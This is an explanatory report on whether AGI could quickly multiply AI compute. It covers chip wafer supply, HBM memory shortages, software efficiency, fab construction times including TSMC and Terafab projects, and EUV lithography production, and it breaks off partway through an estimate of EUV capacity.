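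Learning more from each round of trial wafers could greatly shorten a new fab's ramp-up. In *Why AGI May Not Significantly Accelerate Chip Manufacturing*, the Samsung engineer accepts that AGI might complete the work of process and yield engineers 100 to 1,000 times faster. Each round of trial wafers would still take three to five months. But if AI cut the number of successive rounds from four to two, the fab would save six to ten months without processing any wafer faster. Neither side has evidence on how many rounds a much better engineer would need.

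AI could also direct more labour and money to the slowest step. Binder makes this argument about jobs that machines can't do. If people still had to perform one task in 20, workers freed from the other 19 could move to it, and production could grow twentyfold before workers ran short. Unlike workers, who can retrain, the machine tools in a car plant can't switch to polishing EUV mirrors. The expansion therefore depends on how quickly ASML's suppliers could build more of their own equipment, which national averages don't measure.

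The chip industry's history gives some reason for doubt. *Considerations on Transformative AI and Explosive Growth* notes that chipmakers have used their own improved hardware for decades and grown faster than the world economy, but without explosive growth. This is evidence against the idea that better chips alone are enough for explosive growth. It is weaker evidence against Davidson and Hadshar's view, because chipmakers still needed people for every expansion, and automation would remove that limit.

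### Robots in late 2026

The argument depends on robots far more capable than those now at work. Binder expects AGI to provide them quickly, because an AI able to do any remote job could also operate a machine. People have done skilled work through remote manipulators since the late 1940s, which suggests control has been a bigger obstacle than hardware. Robot bodies are also becoming cheap. Unitree sells a child-sized humanoid for about $13,500, and Binder calculates that a $30,000 robot doing work worth $30 an hour around the clock would pay for itself in six weeks.

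Google DeepMind released a new model for controlling robots on 10 November 2026. In *Gemini Robotics 2.5*, Parada (2026) described it as the company's most capable model of this kind. The company tested it with Mercedes-Benz and the robot maker Apptronik on working car production lines in Hungary and Germany. Apptronik's Apollo 2 humanoids took metal brackets from bulk bins and placed them in containers in the order the line needed them. In *DeepMind发布Gemini Robotics 2.5* (2026), the Chinese news site 凤凰网 reported that the robots succeeded 96% of the time. Google DeepMind didn't disclose how many attempts they made, how long the trial lasted or how fast the line ran.

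If each step of a 20-step job had a 96% success rate and the robot couldn't correct its mistakes, it would finish without an error only 44% of the time. Performance also varied widely between tasks in Google DeepMind's other tests. The technology outlet 智东西 reported in *谷歌端出最强机器人VLA* (2026) that the new model closed a toolbox lid in 93% of attempts, up from 0 with the previous model, and took down a hanging cup in 75%, up from 29%. It succeeded with a brush and dustpan 52% of the time.

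Sorting brackets is much easier than installing pipework in a fab or aligning the optics of an EUV machine. AGI might improve the control software quickly, since better software can run on robots that already exist. But Davidson and Hadshar counted fewer than 100,000 humanoids ever made as of 2025, and in Binder's model robot production takes a few years to reach tens of millions of units. People working under AI direction would therefore probably build most of the first fabs ordered after AGI.

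## The view that compute can multiply without new fabs

Fabs ordered after AGI would take years to add much output, but AI companies could get more compute from existing factories. They could buy the wafers that now become phone and PC processors, or design chips that do more work per wafer. They could also raise effective compute by writing more efficient software.

### Taking wafers from phones and PCs

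The four largest AI chip designers (Nvidia, Google, AMD and Amazon) used only about 11–12% of the world's 3 nm and 5 nm wafers in 2024 and 2025, by Epoch AI's estimates. Most of the rest went into phones, PCs and networking equipment. If AI companies outbid all those customers, they would have eight or nine times as many wafers without any new fabs. They could do this only once, and at the recent 2.5-fold annual growth in chip sales, a ninefold rise would supply less than two and a half years of growth.

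The ninefold figure also holds only if every other part of an AI chip is as easy to get as processor wafers. The same four companies used over 90% of the world's advanced packaging and high-bandwidth memory (HBM) by value in 2025, so extra wafers would have had little memory to go with them.

By 2026 the spare wafers were disappearing too. Chiam, Xie and Wang (2026) forecast in SemiAnalysis's *The Great AI Silicon Shortage* that AI would take just under 60% of TSMC's 3 nm wafers that year and 86% in 2027. The 12% estimate measures something different, so it and this forecast can both be right.

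| | Epoch AI | Chiam and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Wafers covered | 3 nm and 5 nm, worldwide | 3 nm at TSMC |
| Chips counted as AI | Processors from four designers | AI processors, plus the CPUs and networking chips that work with them |
| Period | Wafers made from about September 2024 to August 2025 | 2026 and 2027 (forecast) |
| AI's share | about 12% | just under 60%, then 86% |

Most of the gap comes from AI chips moving from the 5 nm process to 3 nm. Nvidia's Hopper and Blackwell chips use versions of the 5 nm process, so AI companies bought relatively few 3 nm wafers before 2026. Nvidia's Rubin, Google's newest TPUs and Amazon's Trainium3 all use 3 nm.

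Converting the estimates to wafers allows a rough comparison. Output at 3 nm in 2026 is probably between 1.1 million wafers, the minimum consistent with SemiAnalysis's count of smartphone wafers, and 1.8 million, four times Epoch AI's figure for the last quarter of 2025. AI's 60% share would then be 0.65 to 1.1 million wafers. AI chips also used nearly 400,000 wafers in 2025, mostly at 5 nm, and Blackwell still needs about that many. AI's total would therefore be between a quarter and a little over a third of roughly four million wafers. On these numbers, diverting the rest to AI could now increase its supply only three- or fourfold.

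SemiAnalysis's account fits late 2026 better. The research firm Counterpoint found that AI demand for advanced nodes and packaging still exceeded supply in the third quarter (Voltgrid News, *TSMC Hits 75% of Pure-Play Foundry Revenue in Q3*, 2026). Omdia, another research firm, reported that customers had already reserved most of TSMC's 2 nm and 3 nm output (Cyprus Mail, *AI bottlenecks set to continue until 2027, Omdia says*). In July, *AI Chips Drive Around A Third Of TSMC Revenues* (Morgan, 2026) gave a share close to the rough conversion above, although revenue also includes packaging and older processes. The shift to 3 nm may have come a little later than SemiAnalysis forecast in March, since Nvidia had recorded no Rubin sales by the end of July.

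TSMC has no spare capacity. SemiAnalysis expected it to run its 3 nm lines above their rated capacity in the second half of 2026 and to move some production steps to other fabs. TSMC can't install many more tools until it finishes new cleanrooms.

Phones are the largest remaining source, with 437,000 wafers at 3 nm in 2026. Chiam and colleagues calculate that a quarter of these would make about 700,000 more Rubin processors or 1.5 million more of Google's TPU v7 chips. At the 2025 average of 35 H100-equivalents per wafer, all 437,000 would make about 15 million H100-equivalents. That is slightly more than the industry sold in 2025, but less than half of the 33 million it would sell in 2026 if the recent trend continued. Phone makers are also moving to 2 nm, which neither estimate covers, so AI companies would increasingly have to outbid them for 2 nm wafers.

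### Why packaging recovered faster than memory

TSMC's CoWoS packaging capacity grew nearly fivefold in two years, from 13,000–16,000 wafers a month at the end of 2023 to 65,000–75,000 at the end of 2025, according to figures Epoch AI uses. Packaging patterns are much coarser than a processor's, so the lines don't need EUV machines, and outside firms such as ASE and Amkor can take some of the work. Intel also sells a competing method. As supply grew, the four designers' share of CoWoS fell from nearly all to 80–85%.

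The recovery was only partial. Omdia reported in 2026 that TSMC's advanced packaging lines were full and that new equipment for them had long lead times. SemiAnalysis considered packaging tight but easing, and pointed out that TSMC has no reason to build more packaging capacity than its 3 nm wafers can fill.

Memory became scarcer over the same period. Epoch AI estimates that it rose from 52% of the four designers' spending on components in early 2024 to 63% in late 2025, while packaging fell from 19% to 15%. HBM consists of stacked DRAM, the working memory in phones and PCs, and its makers were slow to expand. Dylan Patel explains that they lost money in 2023 and had built no new fabs for three to four years. Models that reason at length have to keep much more text in memory, but memory prices took about a year to reflect this, and the companies took another three to six months to start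 building. Because the fabs take two years to build, Patel expected little new capacity before late 2027 or 2028.

Memory makers can't quickly convert logic fabs to DRAM, because the two need different mixes of tools. Even moving a DRAM line to its own next generation takes a lot of retooling. Newer AI chips also each need more memory. Nvidia's H200 has 141 gigabytes of HBM, and its B300 has 288.

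Memory makers could divert wafers from ordinary DRAM to HBM, but HBM uses about three times as much wafer area per bit, and nearly four times as much with the HBM4 generation. Chiam and colleagues estimate that a 25% fall in shipments of consumer devices would free DRAM equal, in bits, to nearly 80% of 2026 HBM demand. If the wafers used for that DRAM were used for HBM instead, they would raise HBM output by only 20–27%.

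The same figures imply that HBM already takes 20–30% of all DRAM wafers. Diverting all the rest would roughly quadruple HBM output but leave phones, PCs and the AI servers themselves with no ordinary memory. SemiAnalysis's main forecast was that consumer shipments would fall 10–15%. Patel expected a much steeper drop in phones, from about 1.1 billion a year to 800 million in 2026 and 500–600 million in 2027. Ordinary DRAM had also become about as profitable as HBM by early 2026, so memory makers had less reason to switch.

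Forecasts of when the shortage will end have moved later. In May 2026, Epoch AI expected it to last through 2027. In July, Samsung said it would be worse in 2027 than in 2026 and continue through 2028 (Chen, *Samsung*, 2026). By October, SK Hynix was warning that it could last through 2030 and had already committed more than half of its 2027 and 2028 capacity to long-term contracts (Ganglani, *The memory shortage will last until 2030, SK Hynix says*, 2026). Micron was supplying about half the DRAM its customers requested, and its new factory in Hiroshima won't get its equipment until the second half of 2028 (EconoTimes, *Micron Memory Japan President Says DRAM Market Will Tighten Further in 2027-2028*).

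These companies benefit when customers expect scarcity, because that expectation encourages customers to sign long contracts. But Wang (2026), in *Memory shortage could turn into a glut by 2028 as chipmakers expand*, reported that investors worried AI spending could lead to oversupply. Fear of a glut is one reason memory makers expand cautiously, and AGI would probably reduce that fear. Some customers have reportedly already offered to pay for SK Hynix's new production lines and EUV machines. However, Wang's *Samsung, SK Hynix say memory crunch could drag on for years* (2026) also attributes the slow response to increasingly complex manufacturing, which more certain demand wouldn't simplify.

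AI chips could in principle use ordinary DRAM instead of HBM, but the processor would spend most of its time waiting for data. Patel calculates that an HBM4 stack can move about 2.5 terabytes a second, while ordinary DRAM along the same length of chip edge moves 64 to 128 gigabytes. Some AI workers could tolerate the delay, but Patel doubts that customers would want slower ones. He estimates that Anthropic could already run a model at half speed for a quarter or a fifth of the price, but it doesn't offer one.

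### Better chips from the same factories

Forethought describes a chip technology loop, in which AI improves chip designs and the better chips then run more AI researchers. It gives this loop about a 65% chance of accelerating by itself, and about 75% when combined with better software. It bases this on historical data in which each doubling of hardware research produced roughly five doublings of computing power per dollar. It estimates that chips could improve another hundredfold within the current paradigm, and about a millionfold if they approached Landauer's limit, the physical minimum energy for ordinary computation.

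Much of that improvement would need new equipment. Forethought's loop includes research at ASML as well as at Nvidia. A new chip design can often go straight into production on existing lines, but someone has to build and install a better EUV machine before a fab can use it.

The historical data has a similar problem, because computing power per dollar rose partly through finer processes. When fabs are full, the relevant measure is compute per wafer. If that kept growing by a factor of 1.25 to 1.8 a year, the range estimated for 2025, a hundredfold improvement would take eight to 20 years.

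AGI might speed this up considerably, and measuring in H100-equivalents leaves out some of the gain from better memory and connections. But a new design only improves chips that fabs have not yet made. Even if AGI could design a chip in a week, each round of improvement would still require six to eleven months for production and installation, unless production became faster.

### More work from the chips already running

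Better software can reach existing chips much sooner. Forethought estimates that training a new model takes about three months, and improvements made after training take less. Patel gives the example of GPT-5.4, which is better than GPT-4 and cheaper to run, so an H100 can now produce more and better text than it could three years ago. Some AI companies have agreed to pay as much as $2.40 an hour for H100s that cost about $1.40 an hour to buy and operate over five years.

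Forethought estimates that better software could make AI training about a trillion times (12 orders of magnitude) more efficient. It assumes that training the first AI to match top human experts would take 10^29 operations, while a person learns with about 10^24. Closing that gap accounts for five of the 12 orders of magnitude. The other seven would come from learning more efficiently than the human brain, which Forethought describes as the very uncertain part of the estimate. Because the estimate covers only training, it doesn't imply a trillionfold increase in the number of AI workers.

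Software progress would accelerate if doubling the research effort more than doubled efficiency, because each doubling would then come sooner than the last. Forethought's central estimate is that each doubling of cognitive effort produces 1.2 doublings in efficiency, with a range from 0.4 to 3.6, so it puts the chance of acceleration at about 50%. In one of its scenarios, software improves rapidly by a factor of about a thousand and then slows down, and further progress has to wait for hardware.

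Estimates of the present rate of efficiency gains vary widely. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, a 2025 paper that puts many tests on one scale, found gains of about sixfold a year. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) estimated 16 to 60 times a year, compared with about three in earlier work. MIRI measured the yearly fall in the compute needed to match an existing level of ability, and included improvements made after the main training run.

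The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel and Han (2026) ran a more controlled test in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*. They trained small models using different combinations of each year's public methods and public data from 2019 to 2025. Better data made training 12 times as efficient, and better models made it 3.7 times as efficient. Combined, these gains less than doubled efficiency each year. The test covered only small training runs and relatively easy benchmarks, so it probably misses much of what frontier companies have achieved.

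Evidence from Anthropic suggests that the gains at the frontier have been large. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), its chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, wrote that algorithmic progress had dominated the recent growth in capabilities. Most Claude models released in 2026 took fewer than 10^26 operations to train, including some that advanced the frontier. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish made a similar point, according to 自由時報's *AI變強不必一味堆晶片！Anthropic揭Claude進步關鍵在演算法* (2026).

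Some of these gains came after pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict text. Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* reports that Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet were almost equally good at predicting text, but scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's capability index. Reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and receives feedback, produced much of the improvement.

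If the hundredfold scenario referred to effective compute, even modest software progress would reduce the number of chips it required. At the recent pace of chip sales, the physical stock would grow about sevenfold in two years. Software would have to supply the remaining factor of about 15, or nearly fourfold a year. That is below the sixfold estimate, although a method that cuts training compute sixfold doesn't necessarily cut the compute needed to run the finished model by as much.

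### Whether better algorithms need more chips

Testing new algorithms takes compute. If the number of chips stays fixed, a million AI researchers could have far more ideas than they could test. Kaplan's figures don't rule this out, because they cover the training of finished models and not all the experiments that led to them. Anthropic's spending on compute was growing about fourfold a year at the time, and Kaplan called compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research.

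Larsen and Dean (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, a paper from the forecasting group AI Futures Project, estimate very roughly that limiting capabilities research to 15% of a company's compute from January 2027 would delay an intelligence explosion by a year. In their example, the company starts with 64% of its compute in such research, so the limit would leave less than a quarter of that research compute. On this estimate, a severe shortage of research compute would delay rapid software progress but not prevent it.

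Another objection is that some algorithms may work well only in very large training runs. *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* (Davidson, 2026) gives a hypothetical example in which a method makes a small run 1.1 times as efficient and a much larger one four times as efficient. Past estimates of software progress would then include gains that depended on companies buying more chips, so progress would be slower with a fixed number of chips.

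Davidson, who also co-wrote *The Industrial Explosion*, accepts the objection but thinks its effect is small. AI companies probably compare their algorithms every few months, and training runs don't grow very much in that time. In another invented example, a company's new methods look about 3.3 times as efficient as the previous year's at the new, larger scale, but 2.5 times as efficient at the old scale. Companies haven't published the data that would show the real difference.

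AGI could save compute by running smaller experiments, but if the best algorithms outperform others only at large scale, small experiments would miss them. Whether AGI could avoid this problem may depend on how well it can predict the results of large runs from small ones.

Direct evidence of AI speeding up AI research is also hard to assess. For its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR had unusually good access to the company, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Researchers at both organisations remained very uncertain about how to interpret the evidence.

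### How long the gains would last

Suppose AI companies took over all the remaining leading-edge wafers over two years. If wafer output kept growing at 14% a year and compute per wafer at 25%, annual production of new AI compute would grow by a factor of about 2.5 to 2.9 each year, close to the recent pace. Growth would then fall back to about 1.4 times a year, the rate that a fixed share of wafers allows, although production would stay at the higher level. Diverting wafers to AI can therefore postpone a slowdown, but it wouldn't produce a sudden acceleration unless it happened much faster. Memory supply would also have to keep up.

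Chip design and software can keep improving for longer because each new method builds on the previous ones. Each method gives only a one-time gain, so sustained growth requires a steady supply of discoveries. Forethought estimates that software has far more room to improve than chip design.

### Where the three views part

People who hold these views often have different periods in mind. In the first year after AGI, only chips already in production and better software can make much difference. Diversion and new designs matter more in the second year. The Samsung engineer's case for slow growth is strongest over the next few years, while Davidson, Hadshar and Binder focus mainly on what happens after robots and factories have multiplied. So effective compute could jump at first, physical growth could then slow, and an industrial explosion could still follow.

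They also assume different kinds of AI. The engineer has in mind AI that does today's office work faster, while the AI in Forethought's rapid scenario might find ways to build fabs that human engineers would not have thought of.

People also disagree about which delays are physical. The time spent processing wafers mostly is, but much of the wait for an EUV machine is a queue, and some of the delay in adding memory capacity came from companies that feared another glut. The time it takes to raise yield is only partly physical, since better engineers might need fewer rounds of trial wafers.

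The hardest disagreement to settle is whether anything can replace the slowest input. Software can partly make up for a shortage of chips, and outside firms can take over some packaging. Ordinary DRAM is a poor replacement for HBM. Possible substitutes for EUV machines include chips made with older processes and new ways of printing patterns. If none works well enough, the growth of leading-edge production will depend on how many EUV machines ASML can build and how many wafers each can process.

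## How long a leading-edge fab takes to build and which months could be cut

An EUV machine can't print chips until it is installed in a finished cleanroom with power, water and gases. Compute growth after AGI would therefore depend on both how fast companies could build fabs and how fast ASML could supply the machines. Estimates of how long a fab takes to build range from 19 months to five years, partly because they use different start and end points.

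Some estimates of a fab's build time start at the announcement, others at the permit application or groundbreaking. Some end at the first test wafers, and others at full output a year or two later. The OECD's *The chip landscape*, which covers 1,433 fabs, classes a fab as under construction while builders are installing its machines, and as in production from "first silicon". First silicon means the first wafers to go through the whole process, which engineers use to check the equipment. It is a sensible end point for construction because raising the yield afterwards is a different kind of work.

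### The order of the work

A fab needs a site with enough power and water. The owner tests the ground and applies for permits while engineers design the building. Builders need a permit and a structural design before they pour foundations, but not the rest of the drawings. Engineers often finish designing the pipes and wiring while the structure goes up.

The building has to be closed to the weather before crews fit out the cleanroom, where filters keep dust away from the wafers. Other crews can build the power, water and chemical plants at the same time. Tools go in once the air is clean and the floor is stable, and crews then connect each one to electricity, cooling water, gases and exhaust. Crews can install tools in one part of the cleanroom while others finish the next. But the first wafers need at least one working tool for every step of the process, so one missing type of tool can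 hold up the whole line. Owners order the slowest tools long before the building is ready, since the wait for an EUV machine is 12 to 18 months.

Building a large fab takes about 600,000 cubic metres of concrete, 9,000 kilometres of cable and 30 to 40 million hours of work, according to a talk by Herbert Blaschitz, an executive at the engineering company Exyte, reported by Semiconductor Digest. The cleanroom he described covers 40,000 square metres, or five to six football pitches, and holds 2,000 process tools with an average of 50 connections each. The article gives the total as "over 50,000" connections, although the figures multiply to 100,000.

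A leading-edge fab costs more than $20 billion, but the building accounts for only $4–6 billion of that. Paying twice as much for the building to get it sooner would raise the cost of the whole project by at most about 30%.

### Why American fabs take twice as long as Taiwanese ones

Tom's Hardware's *Building a chipmaking fab in the US costs twice as much* gives build times by region from Exyte, which has worked on close to 300 fabs in 30 years. The times run from the start of permitting and design until the fab can start processing wafers.

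| Region | Months before construction starts | Months of construction | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Taiwan | 6 | 13 | 19 |
| Singapore and Malaysia | 7 | 16 | 23 |
| Europe | 10 | 24 | 34 |
| United States | 14 | 24 | 38 |

Permits and design take 6 to 13 months in Taiwan and 14 to 20 in the United States. Construction starts at the lower figure in every region, so some design work apparently continues for another six to eight months while the fab is being built.

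Slow permits, the usual explanation for the American delay, can account for only part of it. Building a fab takes 19 months longer in the United States than in Taiwan, and 11 of those months come after construction starts. Tom's Hardware points out that Taiwanese builders work around the clock, while American and European ones don't. Blaschitz put more weight on experience. Taiwanese drawings leave out half the detail a Western contractor would need, because the crews build fabs all the time and already know what to do.

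American builders had little chance to gain that experience. McKinsey's *Semiconductor fabs*, written soon after the CHIPS Act of 2022 began subsidising American chip factories, noted that the United States had built no fabs on this scale for more than 20 years. Contractors were competing with housebuilders for electricians and other skilled workers. Mechanical, electrical and plumbing systems also arrived late on too many projects, even when owners had ordered them well in advance.

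Exyte's figures are one contractor's averages and may not describe the most advanced fabs well. Blaschitz's example of a 20-month project in Taiwan was a very large fab for an American-owned company that he declined to name. The company was probably Micron, in which case the fab makes memory, not processors. Still, 19 months is roughly consistent with the wider industry. SEMI expected builders to start 18 fabs of all kinds in 2025, and most of them to begin operating in 2026 or 2027.

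### Three TSMC projects

TSMC announced its first Arizona fab in 2020, started construction in April 2021, and reached volume production of 4 nm chips in the last quarter of 2024, about three and a half years after construction began. A shortage of workers who knew how to install fab equipment caused part of the delay. *TSMC's Arizona expansion moves past initial hurdles* (Chen, July 2026) reported that the fab was contributing to profits and still increasing its output.

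TSMC is moving faster on the next building at the site. Chen reported that tools would start arriving in the fourth quarter of 2026, and GeekRadar's *TSMC breaks ground on its fifth Arizona fab* (2026) puts the target for volume production of 3 nm chips in the second half of 2027. In 2024, TSMC had planned to reach that stage in 2028. The new schedule would leave 6 to 15 months between the first tools arriving and volume production.

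TSMC built its fab in Kumamoto, Japan, quickly, beginning construction in April 2022 and opening the fab 22 months later, in February 2024. Volume production didn't start until that December, another ten months later. The fab makes chips on mature nodes, so its engineers didn't have to install any EUV machines.

TSMC's plan for Brazos County, Texas, is at the other extreme, with more than four years between filing and production. *TSMC’s $22.6 billion Texas plan wouldn’t make 2nm-or-better chips until 2031* (Downing, 2026) reports that the filing budgets $14 billion for tools and equipment, most of it in 2030. But the 3 nm fab that TSMC announced for Taiwan in October 2026 should start production within two years. TSMC evidently doesn't need four years to build a fab, even allowing for slower American construction. It is probably spacing out its projects to match the demand it expects and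 the tools and staff it can get.

Company schedules are therefore a poor guide to the minimum build time. Elon Musk has complained that chipmakers expand much more slowly than he would like. He refers to "a maximum rate" at which Samsung, TSMC and Micron are comfortable expanding (van Gerven, 2026, *ASML determined not to be a bottleneck again in the chip upswing*).

### How far Terafab has got

Musk's Terafab is a joint project of Tesla and SpaceX that would make, package and test processors and memory on one site. Fortune (2026) reported in March that it would begin with an "advanced technology fab" in Austin, Texas. The much larger production complex is at Gibbons Creek in Grimes County, northwest of Houston.

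Tesla broke ground on the Austin research fab in April 2026. According to *Tesla and SpaceX Terafab* (Alex, 2026), the company had ordered most of the initial equipment by October and planned to start commissioning the machines in the first half of 2027. Musk wanted a working test chip from Austin in May or June 2027, Cherney (2026) reported in *SpaceX and Tesla's Terafab targets 2028 for volume chip production, Musk says*. The chip would contain only SRAM, a simple, repetitive memory circuit that chipmakers often use to develop a manufacturing process.

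Progress in Grimes County has been mostly legal and preparatory. County officials approved a tax exemption on 3 June (The Real Deal, *Aggieland gives thumbs up to Terafab tax break*, 2026), and the companies announced a $16.8 billion first phase in August. Local outlets disagree about when work started. KTRH's *Elon Musk Breaks Ground on Massive Semiconductor Plant Northwest of Houston* (2026) dates the groundbreaking to August, while Graves's *SpaceX TeraFab breaks ground in Grimes County as construction permits advance* (2026) reported it in December, as SpaceX filed construction permits. Between those months, Jin's *Крупнейший в мире завод по производству чипов Terafab* (2026) described photographs of finished concrete foundations at a Terafab site in Texas.

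Musk hopes for volume production at Gibbons Creek in the third or fourth quarter of 2028. That would be 23 to 28 months after an August groundbreaking, or 19 to 24 months after one in December. Exyte's average for the US is 24 months of construction before the first wafers are started, so Musk would have to build much faster to leave any time for raising the yield. He called the dates "very aggressive" and put "big error bars" on them, and his companies have often missed their deadlines.

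The plan has some advantages. In *Elon Musk's massive Terafab chip-making facility starts to take shape*, Tom's Hardware expects the first stage to use Intel's 14A process, so Terafab wouldn't have to develop its own. Musk also said that ASML and other suppliers had brought forward their deliveries, according to the site's *Elon Musk says ASML and other critical semiconductor equipment suppliers will expedite*. But when an analyst asked whether SpaceX had ordered any EUV machines, Musk didn't answer directly.

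The first phase is also much smaller than the publicity suggests. ABC News' *What to know about Elon Musk's massive $16.8 billion chip factory* (2026) reports a planned 100 million square feet of manufacturing space, over 200 times the area of the cleanroom in Blaschitz's large fab. By Exyte's figures, the first phase's $16.8 billion wouldn't pay for one such fab. County records list a possible total of $119 billion, but the companies would have to decide on the later phases separately.

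### Which delays AI and robots could shorten

An American fab project takes 14 months to break ground and a Taiwanese one takes six, so at least eight of the American months could be cut with today's technology. AI could complete the drawings and applications in days, but officials would still have to approve them and residents could still object. The United States has already exempted some fabs from federal environmental assessments, though Tom's Hardware doubts that this is enough to match Taiwan. A government that badly wanted more chips could go much further, and AGI might give it a reason to.

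AI could also coordinate the work better. McKinsey describes a fab project that finished eight weeks sooner after its managers set up a central system for tracking progress and risks. Blaschitz recommends "virtual commissioning", in which engineers test a detailed digital model of the fab before construction. This could reveal design errors, such as two pipes occupying the same space, but not construction errors, such as a leaking weld.

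Robots would help mainly by working longer hours. Completing 35 million hours of work in 24 months takes an average of about 7,300 people, each working 200 hours a month. The same number of robots, working at human speed for 20 hours a day, could finish in eight months without crowding the site further. Fitting out all 53 fabs that the OECD counted as under construction would take nearly 400,000 robots at that rate, far more than all the humanoids made by 2025.

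More working hours can't remove every delay, as the gap between Taiwan and the United States suggests. Construction time has one part that shrinks with extra labour and another that doesn't:

**construction time = fixed time + labour time ÷ speed-up**

Suppose that Taiwanese crews do three times as much work a week as American ones because they work nights and weekends. Build times of 24 months in the United States and 13 in Taiwan would then imply 16.5 months of labour at the American pace and 7.5 months of fixed time. If Taiwanese crews do only twice as much, the fixed time falls to two months. The estimate depends heavily on this ratio, which Exyte doesn't give. The fixed time would include physical processes and also late deliveries, which automated suppliers could reduce.

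Concrete curing, the best known of those processes, probably adds weeks rather than months to the schedule. Builders can do lighter work on concrete before it reaches full strength, or use precast sections that hardened elsewhere. McKinsey recommends precast sections, along with prefabricated steel and cleanroom modules, but warns that coordinating several sites makes delivery and quality control harder. AI should be good at that coordination.

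Cleaning and testing are harder to shorten. Crews flush the pipes until the water and gases are pure enough, and run the air filters until very few particles remain. They pressurise the pipework to find leaks, then run each tool to check that it behaves consistently. Extra robots could test many systems at once, but each test would still take as long. If a test fails, someone has to repair the fault and run the test again.

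### The shortest plausible schedule

The table below estimates how long full automation would take to get from choosing a site to starting the first wafers. It assumes that capable robots are plentiful, the government approves the project almost at once and the owner reuses an existing design. It also assumes that all the tools are available when the cleanroom is ready, so it leaves out the time to make lithography machines. Stages can overlap, so each row counts only the time its stage adds to the total.

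| Stage | Months added | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Permits, ground tests and site-specific design | 0.5–2 | Judgement |
| Foundations and shell | 2–3 | Judgement, with about a month of curing |
| Cleanroom and utilities | 1.5–2.5 | Judgement, with most parts prefabricated |
| Tool installation | 2–3 | EUV installation now takes three to four months; the reduction is judgement |
| Final tests before the first wafers | 0.5–1 | Judgement |
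| **Total** | **6.5–11.5** | |

The middle of the range is nine months, a little under half of the 19 months a fab now takes in Taiwan. About eight of the nine months would come after groundbreaking. That is close to the 7.5 months of fixed time in the rough comparison above, but the match only weakly supports the estimate, because a different guess about Taiwanese working hours would have given two months of fixed time.

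Tool installation is the most certain estimate in the table, since it starts from how long the work takes now. The cleanroom estimate is the least certain. Crews might be able to clean and certify one small area and start the first tools there, which would save several weeks, but a single contaminated gas line could cause a longer delay than that. The estimate covers only enough tools to run the first wafers. Installing all 2,000 could take longer, and the fab would still have to raise its yield.

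Ten months can make a large difference in the hundredfold scenario, where only wafers started in the first 13 to 18 months count. A fab ordered on the day AGI arrived would miss that window if it took 19 months to build. If it took nine months, it could contribute for four to nine months, though with low output and yield at first.

The first fabs ordered after AGI are unlikely to meet the nine-month schedule, because people working under AI direction would do most of the construction. If better scheduling saved the three to six months that the Samsung engineer suggests, a fab in Taiwan would be ready in 13 to 16 months, leaving at most five months of the window for starting wafers. Robots would make more difference to later fabs, because by then they could build many fabs at once.

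### Evidence that would settle the question

The clearest evidence would be a full-sized leading-edge fab that started its first wafers less than a year after groundbreaking. Terafab's research fab in Austin may provide a partial test by mid-2027. If it produces a working SRAM chip in May or June, that would be 13 or 14 months after groundbreaking. The wafers would need perhaps two or three months of processing, so human builders would have gotten the fab ready to start them in 10 to 12 months.

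A research fab needs far fewer tools than a production fab, so success in Austin would be better evidence of how long it takes to complete the building and a single working line than of how long it takes to install 2,000 tools. The evidence would be weaker still if the first chip came from a process without EUV. A delay caused by a late machine or a missing permit would not change the nine-month estimate, but one caused by repeated failures in cleaning and testing would suggest that the estimate is too short.

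Dates for each stage would also help, because the published averages combine the stages. A record of when a Taiwanese fab closed its shell, certified its cleanroom, received its tools and started its first wafers would replace most of the judgement in the table. The most useful record would come from a project that had its permits and tools ready and worked around the clock. If that project still took 13 months from groundbreaking, robots would have to save time by shortening the cleaning, installation and testing, not just by working more hours.

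## How fast the production of lithography machines can grow

Even if robots could finish a fab in nine months, its owner would still wait 12 to 18 months for an EUV machine. ASML could shorten that wait by making more machines, so compute growth after AGI depends partly on how quickly ASML and its suppliers can expand.

### How an EUV machine works

EUV light has a wavelength of 13.5 nanometres, about a fourteenth of that used in the best DUV machines. Almost everything absorbs it, including air and glass, so the machine works in a vacuum and steers the light with mirrors instead of lenses.

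The light source releases droplets of molten tin and hits each one with a laser three times. According to Dylan Patel, the first two hits spread the droplet into the right shape, and the third is powerful enough to make the tin give off EUV light. A curved mirror collects this light and sends it into the rest of the machine.

Zeiss, a German optics company, makes the mirrors. Patel thinks there are about 18 in each machine. The standard coating alternates many thin layers of molybdenum and silicon and uses ruthenium only as a protective cap, though Patel recalls the layers as molybdenum and ruthenium. Even a good mirror absorbs about 30% of the light, so less than 3% is left after ten reflections. More powerful sources therefore let the machine print faster.

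The photomask and the wafer sit on separate moving platforms called stages. As light passes over the mask, the stages move in opposite directions with accelerations that Patel puts at about nine times gravity. Each scan prints an area of 26 by 33 millimetres, and covering a wafer takes dozens of scans. Successive layers have to line up to within about 3 nanometres, so most of the moving parts have to be accurate to within less than 1 nanometre.

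Cymer, an ASML subsidiary, makes the light source in San Diego. The mask stage comes from Connecticut, and the wafer stage and optics come from Europe. ASML assembles and tests the machine in the Netherlands, then takes it apart and flies it to the customer in several planes. Engineers put it back together in the fab and test it again, which takes another three to four months.

Patel counts more than 10,000 direct and indirect suppliers. He estimates that fewer than a thousand people at Zeiss work on EUV optics, all of them highly specialised. ASML's planned output for 2026 requires about 1,200 mirrors, at 18 per machine. That is too few for ordinary mass production, and a small error in the curve or coating can ruin a mirror.

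### From machines to gigawatts

In March 2026, Patel estimated how many AI chips the world's EUV machines could support by 2030. He started from the number of wafers needed to fill a one-gigawatt data centre with Nvidia's Rubin chips. A 3 nm wafer has about 70 printed layers. Of these, 20 need EUV, and each of those takes one pass through an EUV machine.

| Type of wafer | Wafers per gigawatt | EUV passes per wafer | Total EUV passes |
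|---|---|---|---|
| 3 nm | 55,000 | 20 | 1.1 million |
| 5 nm | 6,000 | about 14 (assumed) | 0.1 million |
| Memory (DRAM) | 170,000 | about 5 (implied) | 0.8 million |
| **Total** | | | **about 2 million** |

Patel gives the wafer counts, the 20 passes and the total. The other figures show how the total could break down, with memory accounting for about 40% of the passes. He then estimates what one machine can do:

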